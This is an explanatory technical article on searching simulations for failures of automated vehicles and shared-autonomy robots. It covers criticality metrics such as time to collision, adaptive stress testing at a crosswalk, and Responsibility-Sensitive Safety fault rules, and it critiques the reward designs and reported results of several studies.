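# Searching simulations for failures of automated vehicles and shared-autonomy robots

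## How a search for failures works and where measurements enter it

Automated vehicles, and robots that work with people, can fail in situations their engineers never thought to try. Engineers can find such situations by putting the vehicle or robot in a simulator and letting an algorithm vary the conditions around it (where a pedestrian stands, when another car brakes, how a person moves a joystick) until something goes wrong. The system under test is the driving software or robot controller whose failures they seek. A scenario consists of the surroundings, the starting positions and what the people or other road users do in one test. A failure is any outcome the tester has defined as unacceptable, which is usually a collision for a car but may be something milder for a robot, such as not reaching the user's goal in time.

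In shared autonomy, a robot infers what its human operator wants and adds its own motion to the operator's commands. For example, a person might use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a bottle on a table. Doing this entirely by hand is slow and fiddly, so the controller helps. It estimates from the joystick movements which object the person wants, updates that estimate as the person keeps steering, and pushes the arm towards the likeliest object. The person gets the bottle sooner if the estimate is correct, but if it is wrong, the arm drifts towards the cup next to it while the person steers the other way. The outcome depends on the person as well as the software, so a test in simulation also needs a simulated human, which is a program that stands in for the operator.

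### Why road miles, user studies and random runs cover too little

The obvious way to test a car is to drive it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far one would have to drive. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. If a vehicle gets through any given mile without a fatality with probability $R$, it gets through $n$ miles with probability $R^n$, and $n$ clean miles support the claim "at least this reliable" with confidence $C = 1 - R^n$. For 95% confidence at the human rate,

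$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} \approx 275 \text{ million miles},$$

which would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years. That is the best case, with no fatality at all. A single one raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 fatalities, or 8.8 billion miles.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has nearly covered the smallest of these distances. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own figures, it had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Road miles can now answer much of the question about injuries. But 8.8 billion miles is still more than thirty times Waymo's total, and those miles came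 from a service already open to the public, whereas developers would like the answer before they launch. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' caveat that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. And engineers cannot learn from an average crash rate which situation will produce the next crash.

Robots that work with people have no such mileage, and their developers rely on user studies instead. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024), a review of work on testing such robots, gives an example of what a user study can miss. A robot arm helps people steam vegetables. The person empties the boiling water into the sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. Every participant in the study finds that this works. Then someone uses the robot in a home kitchen where the stove is far from the sink, and one day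 forgets to empty the pot. The arm lifts the full pot, stretches towards the stove, reaches the limit of what its motors can hold and drops the boiling water. The long reach or the full pot might have been harmless alone, and a laboratory study with one kitchen and a few dozen attentive participants is unlikely to combine them.

Simulation makes each trial cheap and harmless, but cheap trials don't help much if the tester picks them at random. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat each simulated run as a Bernoulli trial, a weighted coin toss that comes up "failure" with some fixed probability. Suppose that probability is one in 100,000. The expected number of failures in 10,000 runs is then

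$$10{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 0.1,$$

so a tester would have to repeat the whole batch ten times to expect even one. The chance that a single batch contains no failure at all is $0.99999^{10{,}000}$, about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure the tester needs about 300,000 runs, and if each run takes ten seconds that is five weeks of computing for one example.

Random choice also seldom produces some kinds of scenes, a weakness unrelated to how rare failures are. Nikolaidis gives the example of scattering objects uniformly over a scene and measuring the average distance between them, which is about the same in nearly every scene. Scenes with all the objects crammed together or at the edges hardly ever come up, and those may be the ones where a robot confuses one object with another.

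### The loop

A search uses earlier runs to help choose later ones instead of sampling blindly. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of detail for describing a scenario. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range. For example, the car drives at 8 to 14 metres per second, and the pedestrian walks at 0.5 to 2 metres per second and steps out at some moment in the first five seconds. A concrete scenario fixes a value for each quantity.

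The algorithm first selects one concrete scenario from the ranges. The simulator runs it, with the car's real software (or a stand-in for it) driving. A scoring function then reduces the recording to a number, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. Suppose that gap is 3.1 metres. The algorithm uses this score to select the next scenario, in which the pedestrian steps out half a second later, and the gap shrinks to 1.4 metres. It then delays the pedestrian further, and some runs later the gap is zero. Only the car's surroundings change between runs, not its software. Random testing would record the first two runs as "no collision" and make no use of the difference between 3.1 and 1.4. A score like this, which shows that the search is getting closer to a failure before it has found one, is called a guidance signal.

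The tester has to choose ranges that rule out meaningless cases, such as a pot that sits where the arm cannot reach it, because the algorithm will otherwise choose those too. The share of failing runs does not show how often the failure would happen on a road unless the tester has also modelled how often each pedestrian speed and each late step occurs there.

The search does not need access to the vehicle's internal workings. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box when its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about. Black-box testing feeds inputs to such a system and observes its outputs. The alternative, formal verification, works from a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but it scales badly. When Zhong and colleagues surveyed the field, nobody had proposed a formal method for a complete automated driving system, largely because the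 neural networks that interpret camera images are so hard to verify. If a black-box search finds no failure, further runs without one raise confidence that none exists but cannot prove it.

Corso and colleagues let $x$ stand for everything the tester can vary, $f(x)$ for the course of events that the simulator produces from it, and $\psi$ for the safety property the system should have. Falsification is the task of finding any $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$. A harder task is to find the most likely failure, which is the violation with the highest $p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is a probability model of how likely each choice of $x$ is in the real environment. The hardest task is to find the total probability of failure.

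Optimisation is the most direct way to do the first two. The tester defines a cost $c(x)$ that falls as events become more dangerous, with a threshold $\epsilon$ below which the run counts as a failure. An algorithm then looks for the $x$ with the lowest cost. The algorithm needs only the final score of each run, so it works with almost any simulator. The cost usually has many local minima, where every small change to $x$ makes the run safer even though a much more dangerous scenario exists elsewhere. A good algorithm must be able to escape them. Long scenarios are a bigger problem because there are so many possibilities to search. If a pedestrian can make one of five moves at each of fifty moments, there are $5^{50}$ possible walks, about $9 \times 10^{34}$.

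A search can also choose each move as it comes up instead of choosing the whole walk in advance. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some state, a decision-maker picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference.

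Reinforcement learning methods learn by trial and error how to act in such a process. They produce a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state with the aim of collecting as much reward as possible over time. In a search for failures, the learner controls the pedestrian or the surrounding traffic, and the car is part of the learner's environment. The reward is the negative of the cost, so the learner receives more reward when the car does worse. According to Corso and colleagues, the approach handles long scenarios and chance events in the simulator well, but it can need a great many runs, and its training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle.

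### Four jobs for one kind of number

Every version of the loop depends on numbers that someone chose. An interaction metric is a number that describes how the system and the people or vehicles around it affect one another. The simplest example is the gap between a car and a pedestrian. Testers use these metrics for four purposes, and one metric can serve several of them in the same study.

A metric can define what counts as a failure. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, a failure occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. This is called a "near mid-air collision", and it counts as a failure even if the aircraft don't touch.

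A metric can guide the search, as the shrinking gap did above, but only if it varies among runs that don't fail. Whether an accident happened is a good definition of failure, but it is useless as guidance because it has the same value for every run until the search finds an accident.

A metric can also keep the failures different from one another. Falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). An engineer may then see the same crash many times and learn nothing about other failures. To avoid this, the engineer can choose properties along which the results should vary. In the kitchen example, Nikolaidis uses how rationally the person behaves and how far the pot is from the stove. Quality diversity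 search looks for many severe failures that differ along such properties.

Finally, after the search, testers can use a metric to judge how dangerous the resulting scenarios are or which of two search methods did better.

### Time to collision and its relatives

Driving research has many such numbers, some from 1970s studies of human traffic conflicts. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews 43 of them under the name criticality metrics, where criticality means the combined risk to everyone involved if the traffic situation continues. The uses it lists include three of the four jobs above: setting pass/fail criteria, guiding a search, and evaluating a test afterwards.

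The best known is time to collision. One takes the positions and speeds of two road users now, predicts how both will move (most simply, by assuming that neither changes speed or direction) and computes how long it takes until they meet. If the prediction contains no meeting, the value is infinite. For a car driving at 11.17 metres per second, which is 25 miles per hour, towards a pedestrian who stands in its path 15 metres ahead,

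$$\text{TTC} = \frac{15}{11.17} \approx 1.3 \text{ seconds}.$$

Whether 1.3 seconds is dangerous depends on what the car can still do. To stop within 15 metres, it must brake at $11.17^2 / (2 \times 15)$, or about 4.2 metres per second squared. If its brakes can manage 8, its brake threat number, which is the braking it needs divided by the braking it has, is 0.52. At 1 or above, braking can no longer prevent the crash. The time to brake, the longest the driver or software can wait before braking fully, is a little over 0.6 seconds.

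Suppose the pedestrian is instead walking towards the car's centre line at 1 metre per second, and is 2 metres to the side of it at the same moment. They will reach the line after 2 seconds, but the car will reach that spot after 1.34 seconds. The simplest version of the calculation treats both as points, which never coincide, so it no longer predicts a collision.

| Metric | Pedestrian standing in the path | Pedestrian walking into the path |
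|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 1.34 s | infinite |
| Braking needed to avoid a collision | 4.2 m/s² | none |
| Time to brake | 0.64 s | infinite |
| Smallest predicted distance | 0 m | 0.65 m |
| Predicted gap between their arrivals at the same spot | 0 s | 0.66 s |

But a car has width, and if this one is 1.8 metres wide, it extends 0.9 metres to either side of its centre line. The pedestrian is only 0.66 metres from that line when the car's front arrives, so the car hits them. The first three metrics indicate no danger even though the scene ends in a collision, while the last two, which do not require the two points to meet, still give small values.

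Westhofen and colleagues describe the same defect at intersections, where the paths of two vehicles often cross, but a prediction that treats the vehicles as points rarely puts both at the crossing at the same time. Modeling the vehicles at their real size partly helps. Time to collision works best when one car is following another.

They also examined which of the 43 metrics could guide a search for dangerous versions of a test case, a car turning left across oncoming traffic, and found 14 suitable. They excluded time to collision and most of the metrics that build on it. They also excluded the metric based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses that testers use to decide whether a vehicle was at fault. In the form they reviewed, the RSS metric was unsuitable because it gives only a yes or a no, and an optimiser needs values it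 can rank.

Thresholds do not carry over from one use to another. For time to brake, Westhofen and colleagues found earlier work that used 0.4 seconds to decide whether braking was still a workable emergency manoeuvre, and other work that used 1 second to sort scenarios by how critical they were. Their verdicts on individual metrics deserve some caution because, for many metrics, they found no published evidence on how well the metric tracks real danger. They relied on their own expert judgement and asked for empirical studies.

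### When the same metric guides and judges

Suppose a team writes a search that minimises time to collision, then compares it with random sampling by counting the runs in which time to collision fell below one second. The search will almost certainly win, which shows that the optimiser works. But the result is weak evidence that the search finds more danger. The comparison is partly circular, because any flaw in the metric affects both the search and the count. For example, the metric does not guide the search towards the scene with the walking pedestrian in the table, and the count does not include that scene, so the team would never notice that its method misses a whole class of collisions.

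This matters more in some studies than in others. If distance guides the search and the tester then counts collisions, the two measurements are closely related, because a collision is a distance of zero. The count is still meaningful, though, because people want to avoid collisions for their own sake. The problem is worse when a failure is defined by a threshold on the guiding metric, because then no step of the study uses any other measurement.

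Using a second metric for the evaluation helps only if it is independent of the first. Many of the metrics that Westhofen and colleagues reviewed are defined in terms of one another. Time to brake, for example, has a finite value only where time to collision does, so it would also miss the walking pedestrian. A better check uses something other than these related metrics: ratings by people who watch the scenarios, a rule about who was at fault, or a repeat of the scenario on a real machine.

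The same reasoning applies to variety. If a tester sets a search to find failures at a range of distances between two objects, the failures will differ in that distance, but the robot may still fail for the same reason each time. The tester has to look at the failures themselves to find out.

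## A car at a crosswalk: finding the most likely collision

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Engineers first used it on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In a comparison at equal computing time, random sampling found none.

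They wanted the most likely failure because some failure is nearly always possible. An oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. A list of such crashes is not much use, so the method weighs each sequence by its probability. Let $x_t$ be what the surroundings do at step $t$ (a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of pace) and $s_t$ the state of the simulation. Among the sequences that end in a failure, the search looks for the one with the largest

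$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a learner that receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ as its reward at each step maximises this product by maximising its total reward.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, first presented at a conference in 2018, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to road vehicles. They chose a simple scene, a car approaching a crosswalk.

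### The scene and the simulator

The road has two lanes and no other traffic. The car drives at 25 miles per hour, or 11.17 metres per second. The system under test is based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car in front at a safe distance. Koren and colleagues modified the formula to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car in front. A crossing pedestrian hardly moves along the road, so the formula brings the car to a stop at the crosswalk. The formula ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb.

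In all three of the study's scenarios, the pedestrians start out crossing at 1.4 metres per second. A single pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane in scenario 1 and 4 metres from it in scenario 2. Scenario 3 has two pedestrians, one starting 2 metres away on the near side and the other 5 metres away on the far side.

At every step the search picks six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's accelerations along and across the road. The other four are errors that the simulator adds to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The search can therefore make a pedestrian swerve, make the car's measurements wrong, or both. A filter smooths the measurements before they reach the driving model.

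The search controls the simulator with three commands. The first resets the scene. The second applies one set of moves, lets the car react, and returns how likely the moves were and whether a failure has occurred. The third reports whether the run is over, either because the car has hit someone or because time has run out. Since the search uses only these commands, a tester can change the driving software without changing the search. The search also sets everything that would otherwise be random, so the same list of moves always produces the same run, and the search can use the list in place of the simulator's hidden state.

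### The reward, term by term

The learner's reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times d & \text{if time runs out without a collision} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the final distance in metres between the car and the closest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how unusual the moves at that step were.

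**The step penalty.** $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how far a set of values lies from its average after scaling each value by how much it normally varies. Koren and colleagues assume that a pedestrian's average acceleration is zero, so that people on average hold their course, and that the average sensor error is zero too. With variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each of the six numbers $a_i$,

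$$M = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The AST Toolbox's *Tutorial*, a guide to software for the same crosswalk problem, gives a variance of 0.1 for acceleration along the road and 0.01 for acceleration across it. With no sensor error, a pedestrian who accelerates towards the car at 0.5 metres per second squared has $M = \sqrt{0.25/0.1} \approx 1.6$. The same acceleration across the road gives $M = 5$. Veering towards the car is therefore penalised less than speeding up or slowing down at the same rate while crossing.

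$M$ only stands in for probability. Under the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that the study assumes, the true log-probability of a move is a constant minus $\tfrac{1}{2}M^2$. Both formulas penalise unusual moves, but they add up differently over a run. Compare one violent jerk with $M = 10$ with ten mild ones with $M = 1$:

| Step penalty | One jerk, M = 10 | Ten mild moves, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
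| log(1 + M), as in the study | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| ½M², from the Gaussian | 50 | 5 |

The study's formula gives the violent jerk a higher plausibility score, although the pedestrian model makes it far less likely. So the "most likely" collision is only approximately that under the study's own assumptions. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) later recommended a step reward proportional to the log-probability itself.

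A run that reaches the time limit without a collision receives a penalty of 10,000. The lowest-scoring collision in the results scored −161, so even a very unlikely collision beats a run without one, and likelihood only matters for choosing between collisions.

The distance term guides the search, and it is the only part of the reward based on knowledge of cars and pedestrians. A run that ends with the pedestrian 1 metre from the car scores about 2,000 points better than one that ends with them 3 metres apart. The term does not affect the score of a run that ends in a collision.

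The penalty uses the distance at the end of the run, not the smallest gap during it. Suppose a run lasts ten seconds and the car misses a pedestrian by a few centimetres three seconds in. If the car keeps its speed, it ends almost 80 metres down the road, and the penalty is close to 90,000. A car that brakes properly and waits 4 metres short of the pedestrian gives a penalty of 14,000. This could steer the search towards scenes where a pedestrian is beside a stopped or slow car, and the easiest collision from there is for the pedestrian to walk into the car. Lee and colleagues had used the closest approach between the aircraft, which avoids this problem.

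The size of the weight on distance may matter less. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a reward of the same form to a commercial truck's planning software, but used the smallest gap instead of the final one. When they raised the weight from 100 to 1,000 and then to 5,000, the share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 93% to 96% and then to 98%. They did not try a weight of zero, which would have removed the distance term.

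### Two ways to solve it

Koren and colleagues gave the same problem to two solvers.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Lee and colleagues had used for aircraft, builds a tree of possible runs, branching at each step. It does not choose accelerations directly. It chooses a seed, a number that starts the simulator's random number generator, and the generator then draws all the accelerations and sensor errors for that step. From a point $s$ already in the tree, the search follows the seed $a$ with the highest value of

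$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average total reward of earlier runs that used this seed at this point, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the point, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search picked this seed there. The second part is large for seeds the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too soon on the first promising seed. When the search reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point, plays the rest of the run with random seeds, and uses the result to update the averages along the path.

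There are far too many seeds to try them all, so a rule called progressive widening limits how fast the search adds new ones at each point. With the settings from the aircraft study, the search chooses among about 25 seeds at a point it has visited 100 times.

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network instead. The network takes in each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs an average value for each acceleration and sensor error. The solver then draws its moves from a bell curve around those averages. After each batch of runs, an algorithm called trust region policy optimization shifts the network towards moves that led to more reward than expected, while limiting how much the network's behaviour can change in each update.

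Unlike tree search, where one seed fixes all the numbers at once, the network can set one pedestrian's acceleration and leave everything else near zero. But the network needs access to the simulator's internal state, which tree search does not, so it is not a fully black-box method. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, called this the network's main limitation. They replaced it with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the moves so far.

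### What the solvers found

Both solvers found a collision in every scenario. Koren and colleagues compared the solvers by the number of simulator steps they used, because those steps took most of the computing time, and by the total reward of the final collision. A reward closer to zero means a more plausible collision.

| Scenario | Tree search: steps | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward with sensor noise set to zero | Deep RL: steps | Deep RL: reward |
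|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one pedestrian, 2 m away | 4.91 × 10⁸ | −131 | −71 | 8 × 10⁵ | −62 |
| 2: one pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 × 10⁶ | −38 | −15 | 8 × 10⁵ | −1.7 |
| 3: two pedestrians | 1.61 × 10⁹ | −161 | −104 | 1 × 10⁶ | −52 |

They write that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search required. This is true in scenarios 1 and 3, where it needed 0.16% and 0.06% of the steps, but in scenario 2 it needed about 43%.

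Koren and colleagues also multiplied the tree-search counts by 100, after averaging them over 100 runs, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single run took about 4.9 million steps on average in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16 million in scenario 3. Compared with these per-run figures, deep reinforcement learning needed 16% as many steps in scenario 1 and 6% as many in scenario 3, but 43 times more in scenario 2. This comparison favours tree search, because its steps were counted only up to the first collision, while those for deep reinforcement learning were counted until the solution settled. Deep reinforcement learning still looks likely to need fewer steps in the two harder scenarios, but by a factor of perhaps 6 to 16 per run rather than hundreds.

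Deep reinforcement learning earned higher rewards than tree search in all three scenarios. Much of the gap comes from sensor noise, which tree search could not get rid of and which adds up over a run. With the noise set to zero, the gap falls from 69 points to 9 in scenario 1 but is still 52 in scenario 3. Both solvers were maximising the formula used for these scores, so the scores show which solver is the better optimiser but are little evidence of which collisions would be likelier on a street.

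Koren and Kochenderfer got more mixed results in a wider test, which ran the solvers from 32 different starting conditions of the crosswalk scene. Tree search found a collision in 21 of them and the 2018 network in 29. The network's best collision was slightly more plausible than tree search's best (−139 against −146), but its average was worse (−230 against −193).

Nobody ran random sampling on the three crosswalk scenarios, so it is unclear how much a search was needed there. Warner and colleagues did make that comparison in the truck study. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the search could distort only the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Random sampling produced no collision in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing produced one in 94.6% of 300 runs. So the method can find collisions even with much better driving software than the crosswalk car's. But it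 did poorly at its stated goal of finding the most likely collision. A rival method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, found collisions in only about 3% of its runs, but they were far more probable, with an average log-probability of −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing.

Researchers have also applied the method to shipping. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, had a learning algorithm steer several ships at once to defeat another ship's collision-avoidance system. Their reward discourages abrupt changes of course to keep the attacking ships' behaviour believable.

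### Collisions that were the pedestrian's fault

In scenario 1, both solvers move the pedestrian into the road and then towards the car. With tree search, the pedestrian almost stops and then turns hard left into the car, while deep reinforcement learning produces a smoother path to the collision. In scenario 3, the car hits the second pedestrian, who moves in much the same way. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for both collisions and conclude that neither gives the designer any insight into how to improve the car.

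Koren and colleagues blame the car only in scenario 2. It ignores people approaching the crosswalk until they are in the road, which leaves it little time to react, and they suggest extending its sensing beyond the kerb. This is a real flaw, but finding it took little searching. In the 2020 description of the experiment, the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk, so at constant speed it arrives after 3.1 seconds. A pedestrian who starts 4 metres from the centre of the lane and keeps walking gets there after 2.9 seconds. The reward of −1.7 fits this, because the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. A single run with no interference should have exposed the problem, and Koren and colleagues already knew that their car was vulnerable to it. In scenario 1, a pedestrian who keeps walking is more than 2 metres past the centre of the lane when the car arrives, so the search had to bend the pedestrian's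 path to get a collision.

Ranking collisions by likelihood does not exclude the useless ones as intended, because the reward ignores how the car behaved. Any contact counts as a failure, and the likelihood covers only the pedestrians and the sensors. Better driving software may make this worse, since once engineers have fixed the mistakes that lead to ordinary collisions, the most likely one left may well be one that no car could avoid. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar problem with aircraft. In some of their 18 cases, a pilot suddenly flew at the other aircraft as the two were about to pass. In the truck study, four of the nine collisions that the rival method found were physically unavoidable by the end.

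Failures that aren't the vehicle's fault can still be informative. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound for every other failure. If the most likely collision requires a pedestrian to turn and walk into the car, that reflects well on the car. This argument holds only if the search has found the true optimum, and they warn that it can get stuck on a local one. It also requires a realistic model of pedestrians, and this one ignores whether the pedestrian has seen the car. Lee and colleagues add that a designer can respond even to a reckless pilot by making the system intervene earlier, though this causes more unnecessary alerts.

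Koren and colleagues proposed the stricter rule of counting a collision as a failure only when the car was responsible for it. This requires a formal definition of responsibility, and Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) later built one into the reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*.

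## Adding fault and variety to the crosswalk search

In 2019, Corso and colleagues tried to correct two weaknesses of adaptive stress testing, which found collisions the car could not have avoided and kept finding the same kind of collision. They used the same crosswalk and simple driving model but changed the reward in two ways, testing each change separately. The first change counts a collision only if the car was at fault. The second gives the search more reward for failures unlike those it has already found.

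### How RSS decides who is at fault

The rules for fault come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on every side, cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into it. The rules therefore require only that a car never cause an accident. The law already requires drivers to take "reasonable care", and the rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), attempt to turn that phrase into formulas.

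The first formula gives the safe distance between two cars when one follows the other. The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow, at $a_{\text{front}}$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ before it reacts, and may even be accelerating at $a_{\text{acc}}$ during that time. It then brakes at $a_{\text{brake}}$ or harder. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of

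$$d = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. For instance, two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but they are not in danger as long as neither drifts towards the other.

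Each driver must then make a "proper response", which depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the lengthwise distance did, the rear car was closing in on something already in its path, and it must brake at $a_{\text{brake}}$ or harder once the response time is over. If the sideways distance did, someone moved in from the side, and both parties must stop moving towards each other sideways. A car driving straight ahead already satisfies this and does not have to brake. A party that fails to respond properly is responsible for the collision.

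Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions occur if everyone always responds properly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formalised the model in a theorem prover and proved the lengthwise rules safe and optimal.

### How the settings change who is to blame

Corso and colleagues applied these distance rules to a car and a pedestrian. They set the lengthwise braking to $0.7g$, or 6.86 metres per second squared, for both parties, and the lengthwise acceleration to $0.1g$. They set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay.

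Someone standing in the road, or walking straight across it, has no speed along it, so the last term of the formula disappears. For a car at 11.17 metres per second, the safe distance is

$$\frac{11.17^2}{2 \times 6.86} \approx 9.1 \text{ metres}.$$

With a response time of one second it would be

$$11.17 + 0.49 + \frac{12.15^2}{2 \times 6.86} \approx 22.4 \text{ metres}.$$

The choice of response time can shift the blame from one party to the other, because response time also enters the formula for the safe sideways distance. Consider a pedestrian standing still half a metre to the side of the car's path. With a response time of zero, the safe sideways distance is zero, and it grows to $1.4^2/(2 \times 0.49) = 2$ metres once the pedestrian walks towards the path at 1.4 metres per second. With a response time of one second, the original formula allows for both parties accelerating towards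 each other during that second and then slowing down. At the study's sideways values of $0.1g$ for accelerating and $0.05g$ for slowing down, each would cover about 1.5 metres, so even a pedestrian standing still is too close at less than 2.9 metres. Now suppose the pedestrian starts walking when the car is 8 metres away, and the car drives on without braking and hits them.

| Response time in the rules | Safe lengthwise distance | Distance that becomes unsafe last | Proper response of the car | At fault |
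|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 9.1 m | sideways, when the car is 8 m away | keep straight | the pedestrian |
| 1 second | 22.4 m | lengthwise, when the car is 22.4 m away | brake at 0.7g after one second | the car |

Both rows describe the same collision. The first verdict is fair, because the car needed 9.1 metres to stop and had only 8. Under the second, the car should have started braking about 11 metres away, before the pedestrian moved, which would have stopped it about 2 metres short of them. But that rule would also make a car brake for everyone who stands that close to its path.

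A response time of zero is also lenient when one car follows another. If two cars drive at the same speed with equally good brakes, the safe distance between them is also zero, so the rear car may drive against the front car's bumper. Corso and colleagues warn industrial users to choose the values carefully, because they affect which failures the search finds.

They also left out parts of RSS that matter at a crosswalk. In the full version, a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so, even if the other party made the mistake. Under that rule, keeping straight would not clear a car of fault if it still had room to stop. The full version also has right-of-way rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority over cars on a typical residential street, but at a crossing with traffic lights, priority depends on the light. Even a car that has priority must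 brake for someone who stepped out at a safe distance.

### Rewarding the search for the car's mistakes

Let $f_{\text{imp}}$ be the share of time steps in a run at which the car's response is improper. The new reward treats a collision as a failure only if this share exceeds a threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$, which the tester chooses. With the constants of the ordinary reward, it is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run is a collision with } f_{\text{imp}} > f_{\text{crit}} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times f_{\text{imp}} & \text{if time runs out without such a collision} \\ -M & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

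where $M$ again measures how unusual the moves of the pedestrian and the sensor errors are. The share of improper steps takes the place of the final distance between car and pedestrian. It also partly answers the objection that RSS gives only a yes or a no and so cannot guide an optimiser, because counting the steps turns the yes or no into a number that can rise gradually.

But the sign in the second line looks wrong. A run in which the car always responds properly scores −10,000, while one with 30% improper steps scores −10,300, so the search gets more reward when the car behaves well. Corso and colleagues say they assume that runs with more improper steps are more likely to end in a collision, which means improper steps should raise the reward. Subtracting made sense for distance, where smaller is better, and they may have kept the minus sign when they replaced distance with improper steps.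 Their paper does not show whether the software had the same error. The term is worth at most 1,000 points, so an at-fault collision would normally still outscore any run without one, and the error would have made the search harder without changing its goal.

Even with the sign corrected, the new reward would give the search little guidance until it is close to a collision. According to the study, RSS classifies a step as improper only when a collision is already imminent. If the car misses the pedestrian by 3 metres in one run and 30 in another, without ever being in danger, both runs score −10,000. The old distance term would have given them different scores. This may not matter at a crosswalk where collisions are easy to find, but it could matter a great deal with better driving software.

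Corso and colleagues ran the experiment with one pedestrian and trained one neural network with each reward. They drew 1,000 runs from each network and kept those that ended in a collision. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions, and far fewer were its fault. With the fault reward, the car responded improperly at some steps in every collision run, and in most of them it did so for more than 25% of the run.

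Part of this result follows from the definition of failure, because once blameless collisions are excluded, every failure must contain some improper steps. The 25% figure would also follow from the definition only if the threshold was that high, and the study does not give the threshold. Still, the study used the same measure to guide the search and to evaluate it. A tester could get a list of at-fault collisions more simply by running the ordinary search, applying RSS to each collision afterwards and discarding the blameless ones. The ordinary search did find some at-fault collisions. The new reward is therefore useful if it finds more of them for the same amount of simulation, but the study does not report how much simulation either network needed.

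The individual collisions are more persuasive than the percentages, although there are only a few. In a re-creation of the earlier crosswalk collision, the car brakes hard and the pedestrian still runs into its front corner. RSS classifies the car's behaviour as proper throughout, which agrees with the conclusion of the 2018 study. In an example from the new reward, the car never stops for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it. Most people would blame the car for that collision, and RSS classifies its response as improper for the last quarter of the run.

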